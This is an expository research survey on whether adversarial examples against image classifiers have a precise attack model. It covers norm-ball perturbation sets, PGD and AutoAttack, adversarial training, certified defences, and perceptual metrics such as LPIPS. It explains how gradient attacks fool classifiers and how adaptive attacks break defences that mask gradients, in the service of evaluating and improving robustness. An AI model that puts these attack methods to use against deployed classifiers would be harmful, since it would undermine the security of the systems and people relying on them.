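# Do adversarial examples have a mathematically well-defined attack model, and what follows for robustness research?

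## The standard attack model and what "well-defined" requires

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Many researchers use the term only for slightly changed copies like these, while others use it for any input designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the wider definition and notes that the literature has no consistent one.

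Measuring how well a model withstands attack requires an attack model, a statement of which inputs the attacker may submit and what counts as success. The most common attack model for images allows every input within a fixed distance of the original.

### The findings of 2013

Attackers were fooling learned classifiers well before deep learning. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), work on spam filters from 2004 onwards showed that a limited number of well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Two papers from 2013 developed this line of research.

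One formulation of the attack model came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013 and posted online four years later, describes the adversary's goal, knowledge of the target system and power to alter data. It then writes the attack as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a file x, high for malicious files and low for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker looks for the x with the lowest score, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max, where d is a measure of distance. Biggio and colleagues searched for this x by following the gradient of g, which gives the direction in which a small change alters the score fastest.

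Their main test was on malware in PDF files, which the classifiers detected from counts of about 100 keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a widely used kind of classifier. An attacker who had no access to the model and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

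The other paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), made the subject famous. In it, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a deep network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to tell apart from it by eye. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps on a screen.

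Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes aimed at that network. One network still classified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Aimed changes about a sixteenth of the size reduced its accuracy to zero. Such changes can also fool other networks. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network and gave them to another, the second network misread 20.3 per cent of them, but it misread none under larger random noise.

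Both papers measure distance from an original, but for different reasons. For Biggio and colleagues, distance represents the attacker's effort, and the right measure depends on the application. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that imperceptibly small changes to an image "do not normally change the underlying class". Later work on images mostly adopted that assumption and the distance measure that came with it, although nobody had argued that this distance reflects an attacker's effort.

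### The game and the robust risk

The attack model that grew out of this work is a game between a defender and an attacker.

1. The defender trains a classifier f and fixes it.
2. A data point x, with correct label y, comes at random from the distribution of ordinary data.
3. The attacker replaces x with any member x′ of a set S(x), the perturbation set.
4. The attacker wins if f(x′) differs from y.

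In the usual strong version, the attacker knows everything about f (white-box access). Gilmer and colleagues inferred essentially these rules from well over fifty papers on defences, many of which never stated them. They also explain that the order of moves matters because an attacker who had to commit to a method first would produce a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender could sample and train on. Since the defender moves first, the classifier has to withstand whatever the attacker devises afterwards.

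The fourth step uses the label of the original x rather than a new label for x′. The game therefore assumes that every member of S(x) has the same correct label as x. When that assumption is false, the attacker can win under the game's rules even though the classifier labeled x′ correctly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the game into a single quantity. Ordinary training tries to make the expected loss E[L(f(x), y)] small, where L measures how wrong the answer f(x) is and E averages over the data. They replaced it with the robust risk:

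E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, S is the set of allowed changes, and S(x) consists of all the points x + δ. The inner part finds the allowed change that causes the largest loss for one data point, and the outer part averages this worst loss over the data. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the robust risk is the probability that a perfect attacker succeeds, and one minus the robust risk is the robust accuracy. Researchers train with a smoother loss because gradients need one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the worst case applies only to the change. The loss is still averaged over data points, so a model can score well even if an attacker can always succeed on particular inputs.

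### Norm balls

Everything now depends on S. For images the standard choice is a norm ball, the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most a budget ε. Three ways of measuring δ are common:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every value in the image, each by up to ε.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
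- The L0 "norm" is the number of values changed, with no limit on how far each one moves. (It is not strictly a norm.)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L∞ budget on these images is 8/255, or about 0.031, for each value. An attacker who changes every value by that much produces a change of L2 length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Under L2, however, the attacker may change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm and the budget.

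### Attacks, and training against them

A linear model shows why a small L∞ perturbation can change a model's output so much. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) give the calculation for a model that computes a weighted sum w·x. If the attacker shifts each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 1 and ε = 8/255, the output moves by about 96. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out and move the output by about 1.74. The vulnerability is therefore not unique to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that linear classifiers have the same problem.

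For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if the image has left the perturbation set, then recomputes the gradient. For an L∞ ball, moving the image back means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

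At each step of adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the model to classify the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unmodified test images and 45.8 per cent of test images under a 20-step PGD attack. Their network with standard training correctly classified 95.2 per cent of unmodified images.

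Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is only as reliable as the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and one searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for that reason.

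### Why the attack model comes first

Mądry and colleagues asked for an exact attack model before any defence. Earlier papers had typically proposed a defence and shown that it stopped some known attack, but nobody could be certain that the attack had found the worst available input or that the defence ruled out any specific class of attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead fixed S, stated the guarantee as a small loss on every member of S, and only then looked for a training method that delivers it. If the robust risk is close to zero, almost no data point can be successfully attacked within S, even by methods that nobody has invented yet. This has since become the textbook order. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers threat models first, then robust optimisation, then certified defences.

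They were less definite about what S should be. For images, it should capture perceptual similarity. They used the L∞ ball as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. The lecture notes call the choice domain-specific and list alternatives, including small rotations, shifts of the picture, and images that produce similar activations inside another network.

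Cryptographers had long worked in this order, and their security games show what an exact definition can look like. In a standard game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages of equal length. A challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and returns the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the game measures the attacker's advantage over guessing. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time (formally, time polynomial in the key length) has a negligible advantage. Each part of the game is exact, and checking who won only requires comparing the attacker's guess with the coin toss.

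In a stronger version of the game, the attacker can ask for the decryption of any encrypted message except the challenge itself, which would let it win trivially. The perturbation set likewise rules out trivial wins with adversarial examples. Without it, the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error. But enforcing the cryptographic rule only requires comparing two strings, while enforcing a rule against changing the right answer requires someone or something that knows the right answer.

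Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand every attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this limited attacker to the attacker with limited computing time in cryptography. As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

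Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), tried to close the gap by writing the adversarial game in cryptographic form. The attacker must both fool the classifier and get past a distinguisher, a function that outputs 1 when an input looks adversarial and 0 when it looks benign. For attacks on images, the distinguisher needs roughly human powers of perception, and they concede that there is no well-established mathematical framework for simulating these. They treat the Lp norms as approximations to this human-like distinguisher, so the game is exact enough except for its central component, which still lacks an exact definition.

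### Three tests

The comparison suggests three tests for any proposed attack model. This report uses them to sort the rival definitions, but the field has not adopted them as a standard.

- Formal: can a computer decide whether x′ belongs to S(x), with no human judge?
- Faithful: does S(x) include the attacks that matter, and leave out every input whose right answer has changed?
- Checkable: given a classifier and an input, can one search S(x) for a violation, or prove that it holds none?

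The norm ball meets the first requirement. A computer can check whether an image lies in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 by subtracting the original image, taking the largest absolute difference and comparing it with 8/255. The dispute is over the other two requirements.

A definition can be unfaithful because S(x) is either too small or too large. If S(x) is too small, high robust accuracy offers no protection against an attacker who uses inputs outside it. Gilmer and colleagues make this criticism, and set out five kinds of constraint on an attacker, from allowing only undetectable changes to no restriction at all. If S(x) is too large, the game penalises correct answers. Mądry and colleagues give an extreme case, in which an earlier paper reported 70 per cent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform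 grey. No classifier can recover ten different labels from one grey square, so the attack used in the earlier paper must have been too weak to find that image. A budget of 0.7 is as formally defined as one of 8/255, but that did not prevent the mistake.

A successful attack proves that a model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack may just have searched badly, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Biggio and colleagues met this problem in 2013, when their neural networks at first looked much more robust than their support vector machines. The networks' scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the search little guidance. Once they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, the attack succeeded against the networks too. Croce and Hein found the same problem on a larger scale when they ran AutoAttack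 on 49 published models with deterministic defences. For 13 of the models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points lower than reported, and for one CIFAR-10 model it was 26.9 per cent instead of the reported 66.9.

A proof can set a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, while an attack sets an upper bound. In Croce and Hein's tests on handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the most robust model classified 93.96 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof showed that its robust accuracy could not be below 93.32 per cent. The true figure is therefore known to within one percentage point, which makes it about as well checked as any in the field. This is an easy case, because the images are small and grey and the model was trained for provability. Computing robustness within an Lp ball exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method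 solves every instance in reasonable time. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that, on CIFAR-10 with large budgets, provable defences did not yet match the robustness that adversarial training appeared to give.

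## The view that the norm ball is an adequate definition

People defend the norm ball without arguing that it describes human vision or how criminals behave. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences whose authors include Goodfellow and Mądry, recommends working on the norm ball while calling it "highly limited" and conceding that it does not match real threats.

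Besides security, they want to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails, whereas a deliberate search for the worst input can. They also want to measure how far machines fall short of people, since tiny changes to the input can reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Both purposes require a region in which to search and a way of recognising a mistake, but not a real attacker.

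### A necessary condition

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which withstands small changes may still fall to realistic attacks, but that a model which fails on small changes will almost certainly fall to them too. Let B(x) be the norm ball around an image x, and let W(x) be everything that a realistic attacker could submit in its place. The argument then runs:

1. A model is robust in the wider sense only if it answers correctly on every member of W(x).
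2. Every member of B(x) is also in W(x), because an attacker who can make large changes can make tiny ones.
3. Every member of B(x) has the same correct label as x.
4. So a model that is robust in the wider sense returns the label of x throughout B(x).
5. So a model that returns a different label anywhere in B(x) is not robust in the wider sense.

The argument does not require B(x) to resemble W(x), so the objection that real attackers ignore the norm ball does not affect it. It does depend on step 3, the premise that the true label is constant inside the ball. If the label changes inside the ball, a model can lose the game by classifying an input correctly, and losing that way is not evidence against the model.

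The premise is safest when ε is small, and a small ε is enough to fool networks with standard training. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet with changes averaging less than two brightness steps, and it is hard to believe that changes of that size turn one object into another. The premise is less secure at 8/255, where some images inside the ball violate it. The argument is therefore very strong against undefended networks but weaker for ranking the best defended ones, because some of their remaining "errors" may be correct answers.

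Step 2 can also fail, though it holds almost trivially for an attacker who uploads image files. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers often assume the attacker can set the model's input values directly, which may be untrue for malware or text. The attackers that Biggio and colleagues studied could add objects to a PDF but could not safely remove them. A norm ball that allowed both additions and removals would contain inputs that no working malicious file could produce, and a detector that failed only on those inputs would be just as safe in use.

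### Labels without a human

Testing a classifier on a new input requires the correct label, which a person normally has to supply. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a "label propagation" mechanism, in which a point close to a labelled point is given the same label. They trace this use of the ball to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

The norm ball greatly reduces the need for human labelling. CIFAR-10 images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction, which gives 17 options (fewer near the ends of the scale). Since each image has 3,072 values, one human label can cover about 10^3,780 variants. An attack program can search these variants and score the results without any more human labels.

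Adversarial training depends on automatic labels as much as testing does, because each altered image needs a label immediately. A definition that required a person to judge every altered image might be more faithful, but it could not be used for this training. However, the automatic labels apply only within the norm balls. The balls around a test set fill only a small fraction of the space of possible images, and Gilmer and colleagues note that it is difficult to evaluate a model automatically on the rest.

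### A toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball to be a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy, and they hoped the solution would carry over to harder problems.

Neither hope has worked out well. Exact evaluation turned out to be NP-hard. The best solutions train directly on attacks from the same ball that the test uses, and by 2018 their robustness did not seem to carry over to other attack models. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within its own L∞ budget of 0.3, yet other researchers fooled it with changes that were small in other norms. Goodfellow, who also coauthored the 2018 critique, added a footnote giving his own view that work on small perturbations could still be useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about deep networks,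 and that it might matter for security later.

Treating the norm ball as a toy problem also requires a stronger assumption than the necessary-condition argument does. If robustness in the ball is only necessary, success there proves little, though failure is informative. But a toy problem is worth solving only if success teaches something that applies elsewhere. Someone can therefore accept the necessary-condition argument and reject the toy-problem one, and the evidence on transfer gives some reason to do so.

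The toy problem has clearly provided a common scale. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also call robustness in the ball necessary but not sufficient, and credit the ball with making quantitative comparison possible. They find such comparison lacking in research on language models, where they consider the problems less clearly defined. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) shows how fine the comparisons have become. It studies why robustness can suddenly collapse partway through fast adversarial training. With a safeguard added, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs without a collapse, which was 0.46 points above the strongest published fast method. Such a small difference is meaningful only because both methods faced the same perturbation budget, images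 and attacks.

The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, which discusses the 2018 critique, gives a less flattering explanation for the norm ball's popularity. It says researchers like these attacks because they are easy: one short equation defines them, and nobody needs to know anything about a particular application. That may well be true, but a convenient problem can still be worth studying.

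### What a proof can deliver

An exactly defined set lets researchers prove claims about all its members at once. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues published it in 2019, does this for L2 balls and works with a network of any size or design.

Take any classifier f and choose a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. Then g answers "cat" for every input within an L2 distance of

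R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof compares two clouds of noise. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, but if the move is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must give similar answers on both. To find the largest possible drop in the share of "cat" answers, imagine the f that is worst for the defender. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers "cat" on the side that the attacker is moving away from. The boundary then lies at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length d, the share of "cat" answers is

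Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Any other f with the same p does at least as well.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. An attacker who uses the full usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 can reduce the share of "cat" answers to no lower than 61 per cent, so "cat" is still the majority answer.

The usual L∞ ball on CIFAR-10 extends to an L2 distance of 1.74, so the guarantee would cover it at σ = 0.5 only if p were at least about 0.99975. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder for f to classify, which lowers p. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if f classifies every one of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", a defender who wants 99.9 per cent confidence can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

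The theorem also shows only that g outputs "cat" out to a distance of 0.64, not that the picture still shows a cat there, so step 3 of the necessary-condition argument remains an assumption. Still, the proof uses straight-line distance throughout and could not start from a set described only as "changes that nobody would notice".

### The record since 2018

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget of 8/255 has risen considerably. The network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018 scored 45.8 per cent against 20-step PGD. Later results use AutoAttack, a harder test, so the comparison slightly understates the gain. A 2019 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, scored 59.53 per cent. The best entry had reached 71.07 per cent by 2023, and in April 2026 the top entry was a 2024 model at 73.71 per cent. Wu, Song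 and colleagues reported a higher result outside the leaderboard in their 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97 per cent robust accuracy and 95.76 per cent accuracy on unmodified images.

Much of the recent progress has come from additional training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the leaderboard's top model used 300 million synthetic ones as well. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network on the original images alone, and it scored 56.85 per cent against a 40-step PGD attack. It scored 73.77 per cent when images from a generative model made up nine tenths of the training mix. The gain is impressive engineering, but it fits the 2018 complaint that the best methods optimise the metric directly.

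ImageNet, with its larger photographs and 1,000 labels, is harder, and its usual L∞ budget is half as large, at 4/255. The most robust network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60 per cent. Bunzel examined 30 leaderboard models in *VanillaBench* (2026), and the best reached 62.12 per cent. Researchers who trained much larger models on web-scale image collections have reported even higher figures.

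Bunzel measured how much less accurate models with this robustness are on unmodified images. None of the 186 RobustBench models in the comparison, all from 2024 or earlier, matched the best standard model. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.80 per cent of unmodified images correctly, against 91.00 per cent for the best standard model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Compared with standard networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels and fewer training images for each, the difference was 17.5 points.

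After more than a decade of research, the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of test images when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Rando and colleagues call this toy problem largely unsolved. Defenders of the norm ball see this as a reason to keep it, since a benchmark is of little use once every model passes. Their argument would be stronger if researchers knew how many of these failures any model could avoid.

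### Broken defences

Researchers published defences that failed even though the definition was exact. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that three papers, two by Carlini and Wagner and one by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed to be far less robust than reported. Many of these defences made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Gradient masking, for instance, distorts the gradient so that PGD steps in useless directions. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a different loss function or estimate a usable gradient by querying the model many times.

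Gilmer and colleagues are troubled that a whole literature relies on one metric when later work so often overturns the reported values. They do not expect this problem to be fully solved, because exact evaluation is NP-hard. They would put more trust in tests on kinds of image changes that the defender held out of training.

A reply can draw on Carlini and colleagues, who argue that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that a defence without a stated threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack at 1.4 refutes the claim. An attack that uses a kind of change the claim doesn't cover may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim. If the designers of the 18 defences had claimed robustness only to "imperceptible" changes, they could have disputed whether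 each attack image qualified.

An exact definition also makes some errors visible before anyone designs a new attack. A larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre and norm, so true robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. It also cannot be higher against an attacker who knows the model's internals than against one who does not. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that violates such an ordering a hardness inversion, and treat it as a sign that the attack got stuck.

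The reply works as a defence of the definition. The 18 failures were failures to search the ball properly, and nobody doubted what the ball contained. The reply is a weaker defence of the benchmark, because a false figure can stand until someone skilled attacks the model. This still happens. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse, which filters small variations out of a trained network's internal signals, scored 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A stronger attack, which replaced the filter with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients, lowered the figure to 73.10 per cent, and RobustBench now ranks the method second. That correction of two points is much smaller than the 40-point drop that Croce and Hein found for one model in 2020. The 62.12 per cent on ImageNet also belongs to a MeanSparse model, so it may be slightly too high.

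Certified claims are easier to refute than reported averages. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) observe that a single counterexample inside the certified radius disproves a certificate, whereas a model with a reported robust accuracy of 70 per cent is expected to fail on some images. They think that such averages hide the worst cases. To look for these, they gave wrong labels to a few training images that a reference model placed close to a decision boundary, trained the network adversarially, and then checked whether a change within the budget could restore the original labels. With 1 per cent of the training images relabelled, the attack succeeded on 91.10 per cent of those that the network had learned to mislabel, compared with 36.82 per cent for a conventional attack on ordinary images. The gap shows how uneven robustness can be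 within one model, but it does not show that ordinary robust accuracy is wrong, since the relabelled images were chosen for their weakness.

That audit dates from November 2026 and uses the L∞ ball of 8/255. Researchers also apply the ball to newer kinds of model. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) built a detector for attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They allow L∞ changes of up to 3/255 and state that the altered image keeps its original label. Their detector caught 99.97 per cent of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. But the attacks in that test aimed only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues see very limited value in tests against attackers who ignore the defence. The perturbation set here is exactly defined, but the result still depends heavily on what the attacker knows and is trying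 to do.

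## The view that imperceptibility can be measured and put in place of the norm

Image researchers adopted the norm ball as a stand-in for changes that people cannot see. Some would rather replace it with a limit based on perception itself, which allows the attacker any image that a person cannot tell apart from the original, however much the pixels differ. A photograph rotated by one degree then counts as nearly unchanged, although many of its pixel values have changed and its Lp distance from the original may be large.

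This proposal needs an exact definition of "cannot tell apart". Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, provides one.

### Measuring what people can tell apart

Simply asking people whether they notice a change is a poor measurement, because the answer depends partly on how cautious they are. Signal detection theory separates caution from sensitivity. It assumes that each look at an image gives the observer a noisy amount of evidence that something has changed. The evidence follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with one mean for untouched images and a higher mean for changed ones. The distance between the two means is called d′ ("d prime"). The observer answers "changed" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. If H is the share of changed images that the observer calls changed, and F is the share of untouched images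 that the observer wrongly calls changed, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used above for randomised smoothing. A more suspicious observer has a higher H and a higher F, but the same d′.

Forced choice largely removes the cut-off from the experiment. The observer sees both images and must pick the changed one, guessing if necessary. The share of correct picks is Φ(d′/√2), which is one half when d′ is zero. The just-noticeable difference is the size of change at which this share reaches a fixed level, commonly 75 per cent, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

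"Imperceptible" can now mean that d′ stays below a stated limit for stated observers under stated viewing conditions. Those conditions strongly affect d′. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), people sat 61 cm from a screen, where the image filled 14.2 degrees of their field of view. At twice that distance it would fill about half the angle, and fine noise would be harder to see. Viewing time also matters, and so does motivation, because a paid inspector looks harder than someone scrolling past. The image matters too. People notice changes more easily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green, so *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a map of the just-noticeable difference at each pixel.

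Recent studies set very different limits on imperceptible change. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and, by majority vote, set the "imperceivable" noise levels at 16/255 for the L∞ norm and 2 for the L2 norm. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), the 330 participants in an online survey first saw a change of 8/255, half the experts' L∞ level, as their example of a highly perturbed image.

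Other studies report detection rates that are hard to interpret without d′. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on models that take images and text. People who knew that some images were altered identified 42 per cent of the altered ones at a budget of 16, and 27.4 per cent at a budget of 8. With the 42 per cent detection rate, d′ would be zero if they had also called 42 per cent of the clean images altered, but about 1.4, well above the usual threshold, if they had called only 5 per cent of them altered. In another test, participants saw 40 images, all of them altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked about 30 per cent of the images from the new attack and 84 per cent of those from the most visible rival. This ranks the attacks by visibility, but because participants had to pick half the images,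 it cannot show that any of the attacks is invisible.

In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean images with copies containing a small adversarial patch. They correctly picked out the copy 4.2 per cent of the time for the new kind of patch and 94.5 per cent of the time for an older kind. However, the test let people answer "both look clean", whereas people forced to guess left or right would have scored about 50 per cent. The 4.2 per cent therefore shows that people did not think they saw a patch, which is weaker evidence than showing that they could not find one.

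### Computed substitutes

Since people cannot judge every image that an attack program tries, the perceptual approach needs a formula that predicts what they would say.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares two images one small window at a time. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average brightness of the two versions of a window, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and c their covariance, which is high when the two versions get lighter and darker in the same places. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and the usual constants,

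SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + 0.0001)(2c + 0.0009) / [(m₁² + m₂² + 0.0001)(v₁ + v₂ + 0.0009)]

The SSIM score for a whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If an attacker brightens every value in a mid-grey window by 8/255, SSIM is about 0.998. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 8/255 at random in a strongly textured window, with a standard deviation of 0.2, SSIM is about 0.99. The same random noise on a flat window reduces SSIM to about 0.48. All three changes have the same L∞ and L2 size, so neither norm distinguishes them, even though the difference is plain to the eye.

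SSIM still compares windows position by position, and it copes badly when things move. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed it after collecting 484,000 human judgements on small image patches. The calculation has four steps:

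1. Run both images through a network trained to classify pictures, such as AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) for each image, and take the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

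d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements, but the distance works well without the weights.

In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues asked which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. They worried that people can choose what to attend to in such a task, such as colour or shape when deciding whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. They therefore ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Deep-network distances matched people's judgements much better than SSIM did, but they are far from perfect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports that, in one subcategory, a simple method that needs no training data scored 55.9 per cent against 46.9 for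 LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues also warn that human similarity judgements may not form a distance in the mathematical sense.

### The perceptual attack model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned this distance into an attack model. Let d*(x, x′) be how different images x and x′ look to people, and let ε* be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The attacker may replace a natural image x with any x′ for which d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw et al. use LPIPS in its place. The game from the first section stays the same, with an LPIPS ball as S(x).

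To check the substitution, they showed people pairs of images, one natural and one altered, with the same timing as Zhang and colleagues. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. Participants called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs "different". The average LPIPS distance of each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of its images that people called different. This correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over many images, and an attacker needs only one image whose LPIPS distance doesn't match what people see.

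Searching an LPIPS ball is harder than searching a norm ball because the boundary has no simple shape. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent approximates both the classifier and φ as linear near the current image, and solves for the step that raises the loss most for a given change in φ. It then moves the image back inside the ball by a further approximation. The Lagrangian perceptual attack drops the hard boundary and maximises

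loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so that the attacker pays a penalty only outside the ball. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image inside.

Perceptual adversarial training applies a faster version of this attack at each training step. The distance can come from a separate AlexNet or from the network that is being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the trained networks against attacks that had played no part in training. One of these bends the picture slightly (spatial) and another shifts its colours. The results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images classified correctly, were:

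| Training | Unmodified | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (1.0) | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, L∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial, worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
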